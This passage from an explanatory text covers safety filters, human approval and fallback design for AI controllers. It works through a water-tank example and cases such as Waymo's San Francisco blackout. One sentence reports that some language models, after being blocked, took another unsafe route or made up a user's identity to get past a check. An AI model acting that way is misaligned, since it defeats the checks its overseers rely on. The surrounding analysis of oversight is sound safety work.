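Sometimes the layer makes the right decision but the equipment can't carry it out. In one of Vyas and colleagues' simulations, deposits gradually reduced the reactor's ability to shed heat. The cooling valve opened almost fully, but the temperature kept rising, and the only remedy was to feed in less material. A filter that assumed full cooling would have approved too much feed. For the tank, an old valve may take four minutes to close instead of two, so engineers should time it regularly and use the slowest result in the calculations.

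A layer can also intervene so often that people stop trusting it. In a larger set of Rosenthal's tests, 534 of 590 interventions happened because the purity target lay exactly on a safety limit. Until Rosenthal added a small tolerance, even an error of about one part in 100 million counted as a violation. The gate still corrected 318 harmful proposals, but an operator would have had trouble noticing them among the rest.

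The same thing would happen if the AI controller aimed for 2.80 m, the level above which it is not allowed to keep filling. Ripples would put about half the readings above the limit, causing around 720 interventions a day at one check a minute. An operator might reasonably switch off the filter to stop the interruptions, and it would then be off when it was needed. Aiming for 2.70 m would prevent most of the interventions without weakening the limit.

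Owners also disable protection because it conflicts with the new system. The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe had its own emergency braking, but Uber's design turned it off whenever the automated system was driving. According to the NTSB's crash report, one reason was that the brakes had no way to rank commands from the two systems. Adding a way to rank them could have kept both systems available. If maintenance staff have to bypass the tank's trip, the bypass should show on the operator's screen and end automatically.

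Finally, a filter prevents only the harm its constraint describes. The overflow barrier never objects to shutting the inlet, even when the tank is nearly empty. A second barrier can set a minimum:

inflow ≥ 1 − 20 × 0.1 × level

At 0.3 m, this requires at least 0.4 m³ per minute. The two limits never conflict under normal demand, because an inflow of 1 m³ per minute satisfies both. But neither prevents contaminated water from entering the tank, or thirty tanks from refilling at once and draining the main.

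Actions that are each acceptable can also cause harm together. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that blocking unsafe actions doesn't reliably make a whole task safe. After a block, some language models found another unsafe route or made up a user's identity to get past a check. In a tank with two inlets, an AI controller could respond to a limit on one inlet by opening the other. The limit therefore has to apply to the total inflow, and every command that can change the flow has to be checked against it.

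The system also needs a rule for when the filter itself fails. Reddy and colleagues built booking checks that let a command through if the check crashed, which avoids needless interruptions. Rosenthal's gate instead blocks the command. If the tank's filter crashes, new commands should not reach the valve, and the existing five-minute time limit would then return the inflow to 1 m³ per minute.

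## When a human must intervene

A filter can limit the tank's inflow, but a person still has to find out why the AI controller keeps commanding too much. For other decisions, a person should give approval before the controller sends the command to the valve. Whether involving a person helps depends mainly on how long they need and how likely they are to notice a mistake.

### Before, during or after the action

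A human is "in the loop" when they must approve an action before the system takes it, and "on the loop" when they supervise the action and can stop it. A human can also review the records afterward.

Having an operator approve each decision can prevent the first mistake, but it is too slow for routine control. The tank's AI controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, so an operator who took 30 seconds to approve each one would spend 12 hours a day on approvals.

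Supervision works when an action's effect builds up slowly enough for an operator to interrupt it. A wrong inflow of 2 m³ per minute raises the water level by 20 cm in four minutes, which an operator can still correct. The pressure surge from a slammed valve is over before an operator can react, so the operator can only review that action afterward.

Reviewing decisions after they are carried out can't prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the same mistake from being repeated. If 1% of decisions share a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer still has to recognise the fault.

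The owner has to choose between these deliberately. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the manual for a platform that runs AI agents in factories, says that a new agent carries out every action without approval unless someone configures it otherwise.

### What should trigger a referral

Any one of these should be enough to bring in a person:

| Trigger | In the tank example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operating limits | The air temperature falls to 1 °C | Nobody has tested the AI controller with freezing pipes |
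| Low confidence | 98%, when the threshold is 99.5% | A mistake costs more on average than a referral |
| Unresolved sensor conflict | Two sensors remain and they disagree | There is no majority, but a person can look into the tank |
| Irreversible or severe effects | A request for more than 2 m³ per minute | Nobody can undo a flood |
| Repeated intervention by a protection layer | The filter cuts three requests in an hour | The AI controller's model of the tank is probably wrong |
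| A change to the control logic | A new model version or a rewritten prompt | The test results belong to the old version |

An AI controller that is confidently wrong never sets off the second trigger, so the others must not depend on its confidence.

The fifth needs a numerical threshold. If ripples make the filter intervene about once a day, at random times, the chance of three or more interventions in a given hour is about 1 in 80,000. Three in an hour therefore almost certainly have another cause. The sixth is a decision for the plant engineer to make before installation, and the AI controller should have no means of making the change itself.

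Severity depends on more than the type of command. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* considers the stakes, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools. HiveMQ points out that changing an alarm threshold on one sensor and changing it across a whole site can carry the same risk rating, so it advises judging an action by its widest possible effect.

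An AI controller that refers a decision to a person doesn't always have to wait for the answer before acting. In one of HiveMQ's examples, a person must approve an emergency stop of a production line. That makes sense if the worst outcome is a batch of faulty parts, but not if someone's arm is caught in the machine. When the tank's AI controller suspects a high level, it should shut the inlet before asking a person what to do next.

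### The time test

A person can be the safeguard only if

detection + notification + understanding + decision + physical response < process safety time

Take the tank at 3.5 m with the valve stuck fully open. It overflows in 5 minutes. Suppose the operator's response goes like this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Software detects the rise | 1 |
| The alarm reaches the operator | 1 |
| The operator works out what is wrong | 4 |
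| The operator decides what to do | 2 |
| A second valve closes | 2 |
| Total | 10 |

By then, 10 m³ of water has spilled over the rim in five minutes. This operator cannot be the safeguard, because even an instant decision and an instant valve would leave a six-minute delay, which is still too long.

An alarm early enough for this operator to act before the trip would also go off in normal operation. At full inflow the water rises 1 m in the ten minutes the operator needs, so the alarm would have to sound at 3.70 − 1.00 − 0.20 = 2.50 m, allowing for errors in both sensors. The AI controller is allowed to fill the tank to 2.8 m. The company therefore has to lower the working range, fit a narrower pipe or help the operator understand the problem faster.

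The trip also needs part of the time. PTQ (2025), a refining industry magazine, divides the process safety time into the time before the level reaches the trip point and the time left for the automatic response. From 3.0 m at full inflow, the tank reaches the trip point in seven minutes, with three left for the response. Sensor errors can use up two of the seven minutes, which leaves the operator the five that the engineers assumed when they set the alarm.

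Real operators often miss such deadlines. White says in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* that a disproportionate share of process accidents involved operator actions that went wrong or came too late.

### Time allowed and time taken

The British fuel storage example allowed five minutes. A 2001 handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, allows ten minutes for a simple, well-documented action. Safety analysts commonly assume that an operator who hears an alarm will respond correctly nine times in ten. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to achieve that rate.

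Nuclear practice is much more cautious. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that automatic systems should handle a fault for about 30 minutes without human action. The guidance quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests minimum times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions in the plant.

European reactor regulators count the 30 minutes from the event that starts the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the operator learns of it. If the alarm takes ten minutes to sound, ONR's deadline falls ten minutes later.

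A 30-minute allowance would put the tank's high alarm at 0.50 m, which is below the low alarm. The company would therefore have to rely entirely on the automatic trip or argue for a shorter allowance because a tank is simpler to diagnose than a reactor. ONR accepts that kind of argument for simpler facilities if the owner justifies it.

Engineers can also base the alarm level on the time operators need to act. At one American reactor, a low level in a water storage tank starts a sequence that includes more than ten manual actions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how the alarm level was chosen to give operators time for these actions.

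The time drivers need to take over from an automated car varies widely. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any emergency, and some needed nearly 26 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26 seconds.

A driver can also touch the wheel before regaining control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation handed over. A takeover time measured only to the first movement therefore leaves out part of what the time test has to cover.

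### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself makes it harder for a human to take over. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the system. But after about half an hour, even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display on which little happens. An alarm can signal abnormal readings, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

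Operators' skills also fade. After months of watching, an experienced operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new level may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced one does. The operator also lacks recent knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone called in by an alarm can't do.

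"Ironies of Automation" calls checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task" when the computer is there because it decides better and faster than a person. This is persuasive for individual commands, since an operator can't recalculate the best inflow every minute. But the operator can see that a tank is at 2.9 m and still filling. Supervising results is easier than supervising decisions, provided the display shows the results clearly.

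Bainbridge drew on experience and earlier research. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a related problem by asking students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events, while those with one caught only 59% of the events the aid did not report. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments showed it was wrong. Researchers call both kinds of error automation bias, and later experiments found them among airline pilots.

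### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

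French investigators found that the airspeed readings were unreliable for less than a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

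The crew knew at once that something was wrong, and pushing the nose down takes only a second or two, but they spent nearly all the available time trying to understand the problem and never did. The stall warning made this harder because the computers treated data at very low measured speeds as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

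Other crews had survived similar losses of airspeed readings, so the task wasn't impossible. But the investigators found that these co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude when those readings were unreliable. A plan that gives an operator five minutes to deal with a fault needs evidence that operators can diagnose it in that time.

### What people miss when they approve an agent's actions

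Recent experiments with software agents suggest that people miss a great deal when reviewing proposals, even though this should be easier than taking over an aircraft because the reviewer can take time and the proposal is on the screen.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect, so time spent was a better sign of a good review than confidence.

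Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the tank, this suggests choosing reviewers who understand water systems over people who are used to the software.

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so their reviews did distinguish between the two to some extent.

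Another group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, they blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Still, a rule to ask the operator only postpones the decision. If the water company already knows that the AI controller should never switch off a sensor, it should forbid that action in advance.

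Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest catch rate. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used the result to justify replacing permission requests in its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Plant operators would probably be more careful with a real valve. The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to working systems.

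### How routine approval loses value

In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower change among 400 people who regularly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

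That looks like fading attention, but Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, some of the extra approvals were justified.

A weak review also reduces the savings in the earlier cost calculation. When the AI controller is 99% confident and a wrong inflow costs £1,000, a perfect reviewer saves an average of £10 per referral. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong proposals saves £6, and one who catches 13.6% saves £1.36, even if neither ever refuses a good proposal. Each referral costs £5 of the operator's time, so using the last reviewer costs more than it saves unless the review improves.

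Sending more decisions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety, according to the computer model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). In an invented example, suppose an AI controller makes five dangerous proposals a month. If it refers only its riskiest requests, the operator sees four of the five and, being attentive, catches 60% of those, or 2.4 on average. If it refers everything, the operator sees all five but, being tired, catches only 10%, or 0.5. The model's result doesn't come from tests on people, but the fall in Anthropic's figures is consistent with it.

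People seem to look harder at decisions that mean something to them. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 3% of its requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns. Even so, the tank's operator is likely to think harder about approving tonight's filling plan than about approving forty valve movements.

### What an approval request must contain

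A request such as "Set valve 1 to 83%. Approve?" doesn't help an operator decide, because it states the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and computer files, and found 31 in which the approval request had this problem. A short command can run a long script, and approving the command approves everything in the script.

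EngX recommends a short packet with the proposed action, the key inputs, the reason, what happens next and how to undo it. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers also wanted to know whether the action matched what they had asked for and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. For the tank, a usable request might read:

- **Action:** raise the inflow from 1 to 2.5 m³ per minute for ten minutes.
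- **Expected effect:** the level rises from 1.20 to 1.95 m.
- **Reason:** the supply main closes for repairs at 18:00.
- **Evidence:** the sensors read 1.21, 1.20 and 1.19 m, and the flow meters agree. The repair notice is two days old and nobody has confirmed it.
- **If it goes wrong:** with the valve stuck at this setting, the tank overflows in about 37 minutes.
- **To undo it:** return the inflow to 1 m³ per minute, which takes two minutes.
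- **Deadline:** 17:40. Until someone answers, the inflow stays at 1 m³ per minute.

The request should include the weakest piece of evidence so that the operator knows what to check. Here, the operator could find out with one phone call whether the repair is going ahead. The request must also make clear whether the action has already happened. HiveMQ's sample request for a threshold change begins "I adjusted the threshold", although in that mode the agent is supposed to wait for a reply before making the change.

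A better layout may not be enough to help operators catch wrong requests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. The water company should therefore measure whether operators catch wrong requests rather than whether they like the screen.

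### Practice and drills

One way to measure how reliably reviewers catch wrong requests is to plant some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends harmless tests in which software blocks the action even if the reviewer approves it. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the tank's operators catch all of 20 independent planted requests, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of requests like those.

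Takeovers need a different test. The time to acknowledge an alarm is not very informative, so the same guidance also includes the time to competent control as a measure. For fires at nuclear plants, the NRC expects staff to carry out the manual actions, as far as possible, in timed demonstrations. For the tank, the test would start with a simulated stuck valve and end when the operator has closed the second valve by hand. It should use the slowest acceptable run rather than the average, because the slowest operator may be on duty when a real valve sticks.

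Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that isn't possible. A crude simulator can teach how a tank fills and drains, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. They can't rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so training should also teach general methods, such as checking the flow meters when the tank level reading makes no sense. Bainbridge finds it ironic that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

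Feedback seems to help, at least briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of that. A visible failure also sharpened attention, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an annual drill won't keep people alert in the following months.

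### Added safety or shifted blame

Human review can help because people can do things the automatic equipment can't. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a safety consultancy, argues that an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. An operator can also learn from a phone call that the outlet is about to close. If the operator fails one time in ten and the tank's trip fails one time in 30, both will fail once in 300 demands. This assumes that the operator's alarm and the trip don't share a sensor or another common cause of failure.

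The opposing argument is that a reviewer often can't prevent the accident but is there to take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The blame had a basis, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, which is the kind of task Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier.

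Measurements can partly determine which argument fits a particular plant. Review adds safety if the tank's operator has five minutes, needs four, sees the evidence and catches most of the planted errors. If the operator needs ten minutes or approves everything, the AI controller is in practice running the tank alone, regardless of company policy, and the operator's approval mostly determines who is held responsible for a flood.

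## What happens when no human answers in time

An operator who would have caught a bad command can't do so while the request for review is still in a queue. An AI controller that refers decisions to people therefore needs enough operators to answer in time, and a plan for when nobody does.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request for confirmation and waits for an answer before going.

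Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

1. From about noon, some signals were dark. For several hours, the cars crossed these junctions without notable trouble.
2. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power.
3. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions.
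4. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up the work of parking or recalling cars.
5. The next day, it resumed service except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the others, someone had to retrieve the car.

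That is almost two stops per car, so the figure doesn't mean 1,593 cars were stranded. Waymo adds that dark signals didn't cause all the stops. Some cars were in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and without expert review nobody can be certain each one needed help. But the count leaves out every wait shorter than two minutes.

It also treats a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop alike. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) wrote in November, in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, that Waymo still redacts the length of stoppages from its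 regular reports to the state.

The hearing partly explained the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. Waymo wanted riders to reach their destinations, and the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both factors are likely to arise in other emergencies, so a plan has to allow for them.

### What the city recorded

City staff found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the worst of them. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third to make room for other units. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents,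 delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers trying to report stuck cars called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The outage had overloaded the hotline as well as the remote assistants. Waymo had some warning of this from an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response until the mayor texted the company.

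Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Suspending the ride service stops new trips, but hundreds of cars still have to find somewhere to park or cross dark junctions to return to a depot.

SFMTA warns that the city keeps its records to run emergency services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and that it can be hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to automated vehicles. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved, while the city counted at least four.

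### How a queue gets out of control

Whether remote assistants can keep up depends on their load:

load = requests per minute × minutes per request / number of staff

If the load stays below 1, the staff can clear the requests. Above 1, the queue grows.

If a fleet of 800 vehicles is driving during a blackout and each vehicle meets a dark traffic signal every four minutes, the fleet has 200 such encounters a minute. Twenty human assistants who take 30 seconds per question can answer 40 questions a minute.

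| Encounters that prompt a question | Questions per minute | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.25 | Almost no waiting |
| 19% | 38 | 0.95 | An average wait of about 20 seconds |
| 30% | 60 | 1.5 | The queue starts growing by 20 a minute |

(The middle row uses the standard formula for questions that arrive at random and take varying times to answer.) The service appears to work well until just before it fails, because most vehicles still get an answer quickly even at 95% load.

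The queue doesn't grow forever, since a waiting vehicle meets no more signals. If *W* vehicles are waiting, the other 800 − *W* ask 0.075 questions a minute each. The queue levels off when they ask exactly as many as the staff can answer:

0.075 × (800 − *W*) = 40, which gives *W* = 267

A third of the fleet is then standing still, and each question takes nearly seven minutes to resolve. About 80 vehicles are waiting after five minutes and 240 after half an hour, so an early alert makes a large difference.

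A blackout, a flood or a bad software update makes every vehicle uncertain at once. This is a common-cause failure of the vehicles' confidence, and the human backup fails too because all the vehicles share the same staff. A company that planned from ordinary days would not expect it. If each encounter independently had a 5% chance of prompting a question, there would usually be 4 to 16 questions a minute, and 40 would be practically impossible.

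### Waymo's fixes

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The cars did request help as designed. But under that design, their progress through junctions without working traffic lights depended on how many human assistants were available, so the software and the staffing have to be judged together.

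Some of the changes reduce the number of questions cars ask. A Waymo manager told Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, so a car that meets a dark signal there doesn't need to ask an assistant. Other changes speed up the response. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can rank problems by urgency. Waymo also says it can bring in more staff during a surge, but at the hearing it couldn't say how many, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

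Letting cars proceed without asking addresses the main cause, but it removes a check that Waymo introduced out of caution during its early operations. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout. By the 3/*p* rule, even 7,000 independent crossings without a failure would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 2,300, which would still allow one failure every 12 minutes at the invented fleet's 200 crossings a minute. Assistants also confirmed some of the crossings, presumably including many of the harder ones. The change is probably still right, because a car standing in a junction during an emergency is also dangerous, but the 7,000 crossings are not enough evidence to establish how safe it is.

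The fix also covers only dark traffic signals. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in the Cyprus Mail article *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the invented fleet, doubling the staff from 20 to 40 people half an hour into the blackout would clear the backlog in under ten minutes. But the company would need 20 more trained people ready to start at once, and an earthquake might keep them from reaching their desks.

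### Staffing and network delay

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car requested help once at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The real load could be far lower or higher, but outsiders can't calculate it because all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their vehicles need help.

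They were more willing to discuss network delay, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way figures, with a dash where it gives none:

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | – |
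| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 | – |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 7 metres in 500. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

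The report criticises Waymo for using assistants abroad, partly because of the longer delay. An extra tenth of a second matters little to a car that has already stopped, and it can't explain stops of two minutes or more. Delay matters more when a car is moving, because an outdated picture can lead the assistant to give a wrong answer. A useful standard would cover the whole time from question to answer, including time in the queue, and apply on the worst days as well as average ones.

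### Other fleets that stopped

More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A screen in one car displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

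*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that police said there were no injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis. More human assistants might not have helped if the fault had disabled the cars' driving systems. The passengers needed a car that could still reach the side of the road, or at least a crew that arrived at the time shown on the screen.

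On 4 July 2026, traffic and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood still until their batteries ran out, and that roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that the mayor raised the problem with the state. An answer from a human assistant is little help when a car has no open route. Waiting uses energy, so any plan for a car to wait should reserve enough charge for it to move afterwards.

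The flooded streets that stopped Waymo cars in November 2026 were yet another kind of problem. A rule written for dark traffic signals would not have helped with any of these stoppages.

### Choosing a fallback state

A fallback state is the condition a system moves to when it can no longer operate within its limits. For the tank, the choices are:

| Fallback | In the tank example | When it goes wrong |
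|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shut the inlet | From 2 m, the tank runs dry in forty minutes |
| Hold the last safe value | Keep the inflow at 1 m³ per minute | The outflow changes |
| Return to conventional control | An ordinary level controller aims for 2 m | The level sensor caused the problem |
| Continue in reduced form | The AI controller keeps working but may request at most 1.5 m³ per minute | The AI controller caused the problem |

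The fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. If the only problem is that the operator isn't answering, the AI controller can reasonably continue within tighter limits. If the AI controller's commands have stopped making sense, the ordinary controller should take over. If nobody knows the water level, the ordinary controller can't regulate it either, but holding the inflow steady gives someone time to inspect the tank.

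Stopping can leave a car's passengers in danger, as it did on the Wuhan ring road. Interiano wrote to Markey that Aurora's trucks should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant responds. Motional wrote in its letter that its cars move to or stay in a safe position and come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection. Markey's office objects that such plans assume a vehicle can reach the roadside without the advice it requested. The objection is strongest when the car requests help late, for example in the middle of a junction, where it may have nowhere to pull over.

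Stopping a pump can be as dangerous as leaving it running. Suppose a pump keeps a road underpass dry during a storm. Rain adds 2 m³ of water a minute, and the pit below the road has room for another 20 m³. If the pump stops, water reaches the road in ten minutes. Holding the last pumping rate works until the rain ends, but then the pump empties the pit, and running dry may damage it. The best fallback is a float switch that starts the pump when the water is high and stops it when the water is low.

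On a power grid, stopping can do harm within seconds. Suppose a 50 Hz grid supplies 10,000 MW, and its spinning generators store as much energy as the grid uses in five seconds. An AI controller loses its connection and shuts down power plants supplying 500 MW. Without any other response, the frequency initially falls by

(500 / 10,000) × 50 / (2 × 5) = 0.25 Hz per second

If power plants cut their output when no human answers, the grid's frequency can fall to 49 Hz in four seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. Some grids start disconnecting customers automatically at around that frequency. If the plants hold their last output instead, the grid stays up for a while, but supply gradually stops matching demand. Conventional governors solve this by measuring the frequency at each plant and adjusting that plant's output, without needing outside instructions.

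### Setting a timeout

A system that asks a person also needs a time limit for the answer:

longest wait = time until harm − time the fallback needs − safety margin

Suppose the tank's supply main fails when the sensors read 1.5 m, and the level falls by 5 cm a minute. Someone must set off for the bypass valve by the time the reading is 0.60 m, which leaves 18 minutes. The AI controller could ask the operator at once, call the supervisor after 6 minutes and call the on-call engineer after 12. If nobody has answered after 18 minutes, the low alarm should send the nearest worker to open the valve without further approval.

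The default after a timeout should depend on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse. The system shouldn't treat silence as permission to raise the inflow above 2 m³ per minute, because the tank might overflow. It can treat silence as permission to send someone to the bypass valve, because a mistake would only waste a walk. It should ignore a late answer, as it would any other expired command, because permission to add water at 1.2 m may be dangerous to act on at 2.7 m.

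A timeout that resends an unanswered question can make the queue longer. If the 267 waiting vehicles in the invented fleet each resent their question every minute, they would add 267 duplicates a minute, while staff can clear only 40 questions a minute. A repeated question should therefore replace the earlier one and keep its place in the queue.

Assistants sometimes need to answer requests out of order. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. If ten cars are stuck behind one another, answering the other nine doesn't help until the front car moves. A car blocking an ambulance should get help before any of them. This requires software that ranks requests across the whole fleet instead of handling each car separately.

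### Losing the connection

A broken connection and a busy assistant have the same effect on a waiting vehicle, because neither produces an answer. A regular signal between the two ends can show whether the connection still works. If the tank and the control room exchange a short message every ten seconds, each can treat three missing messages in a row as a lost connection. At full inflow, the water rises 5 cm in those 30 seconds, which is acceptable anywhere in the working range.

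The equipment must store its fallback locally, since nobody can send instructions over a broken link. The December blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's new way of marking a blacked-out region depends on sending the cars a message. A car that can't receive it needs another clue, such as having met three dark traffic signals in a row.

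A second mobile network is little use as a backup if the same power cut takes down both. If every vehicle stops when it loses contact, one network failure stops the whole fleet, which can be bad for a city even if the rule is sensible for a single vehicle. Vehicles that can finish crossing a junction, continue slowly to a quiet street and park there without help would block far less traffic. Companies should test this by disconnecting many vehicles at once, because they can't learn from one car where 800 would park.

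### Handing over control smoothly

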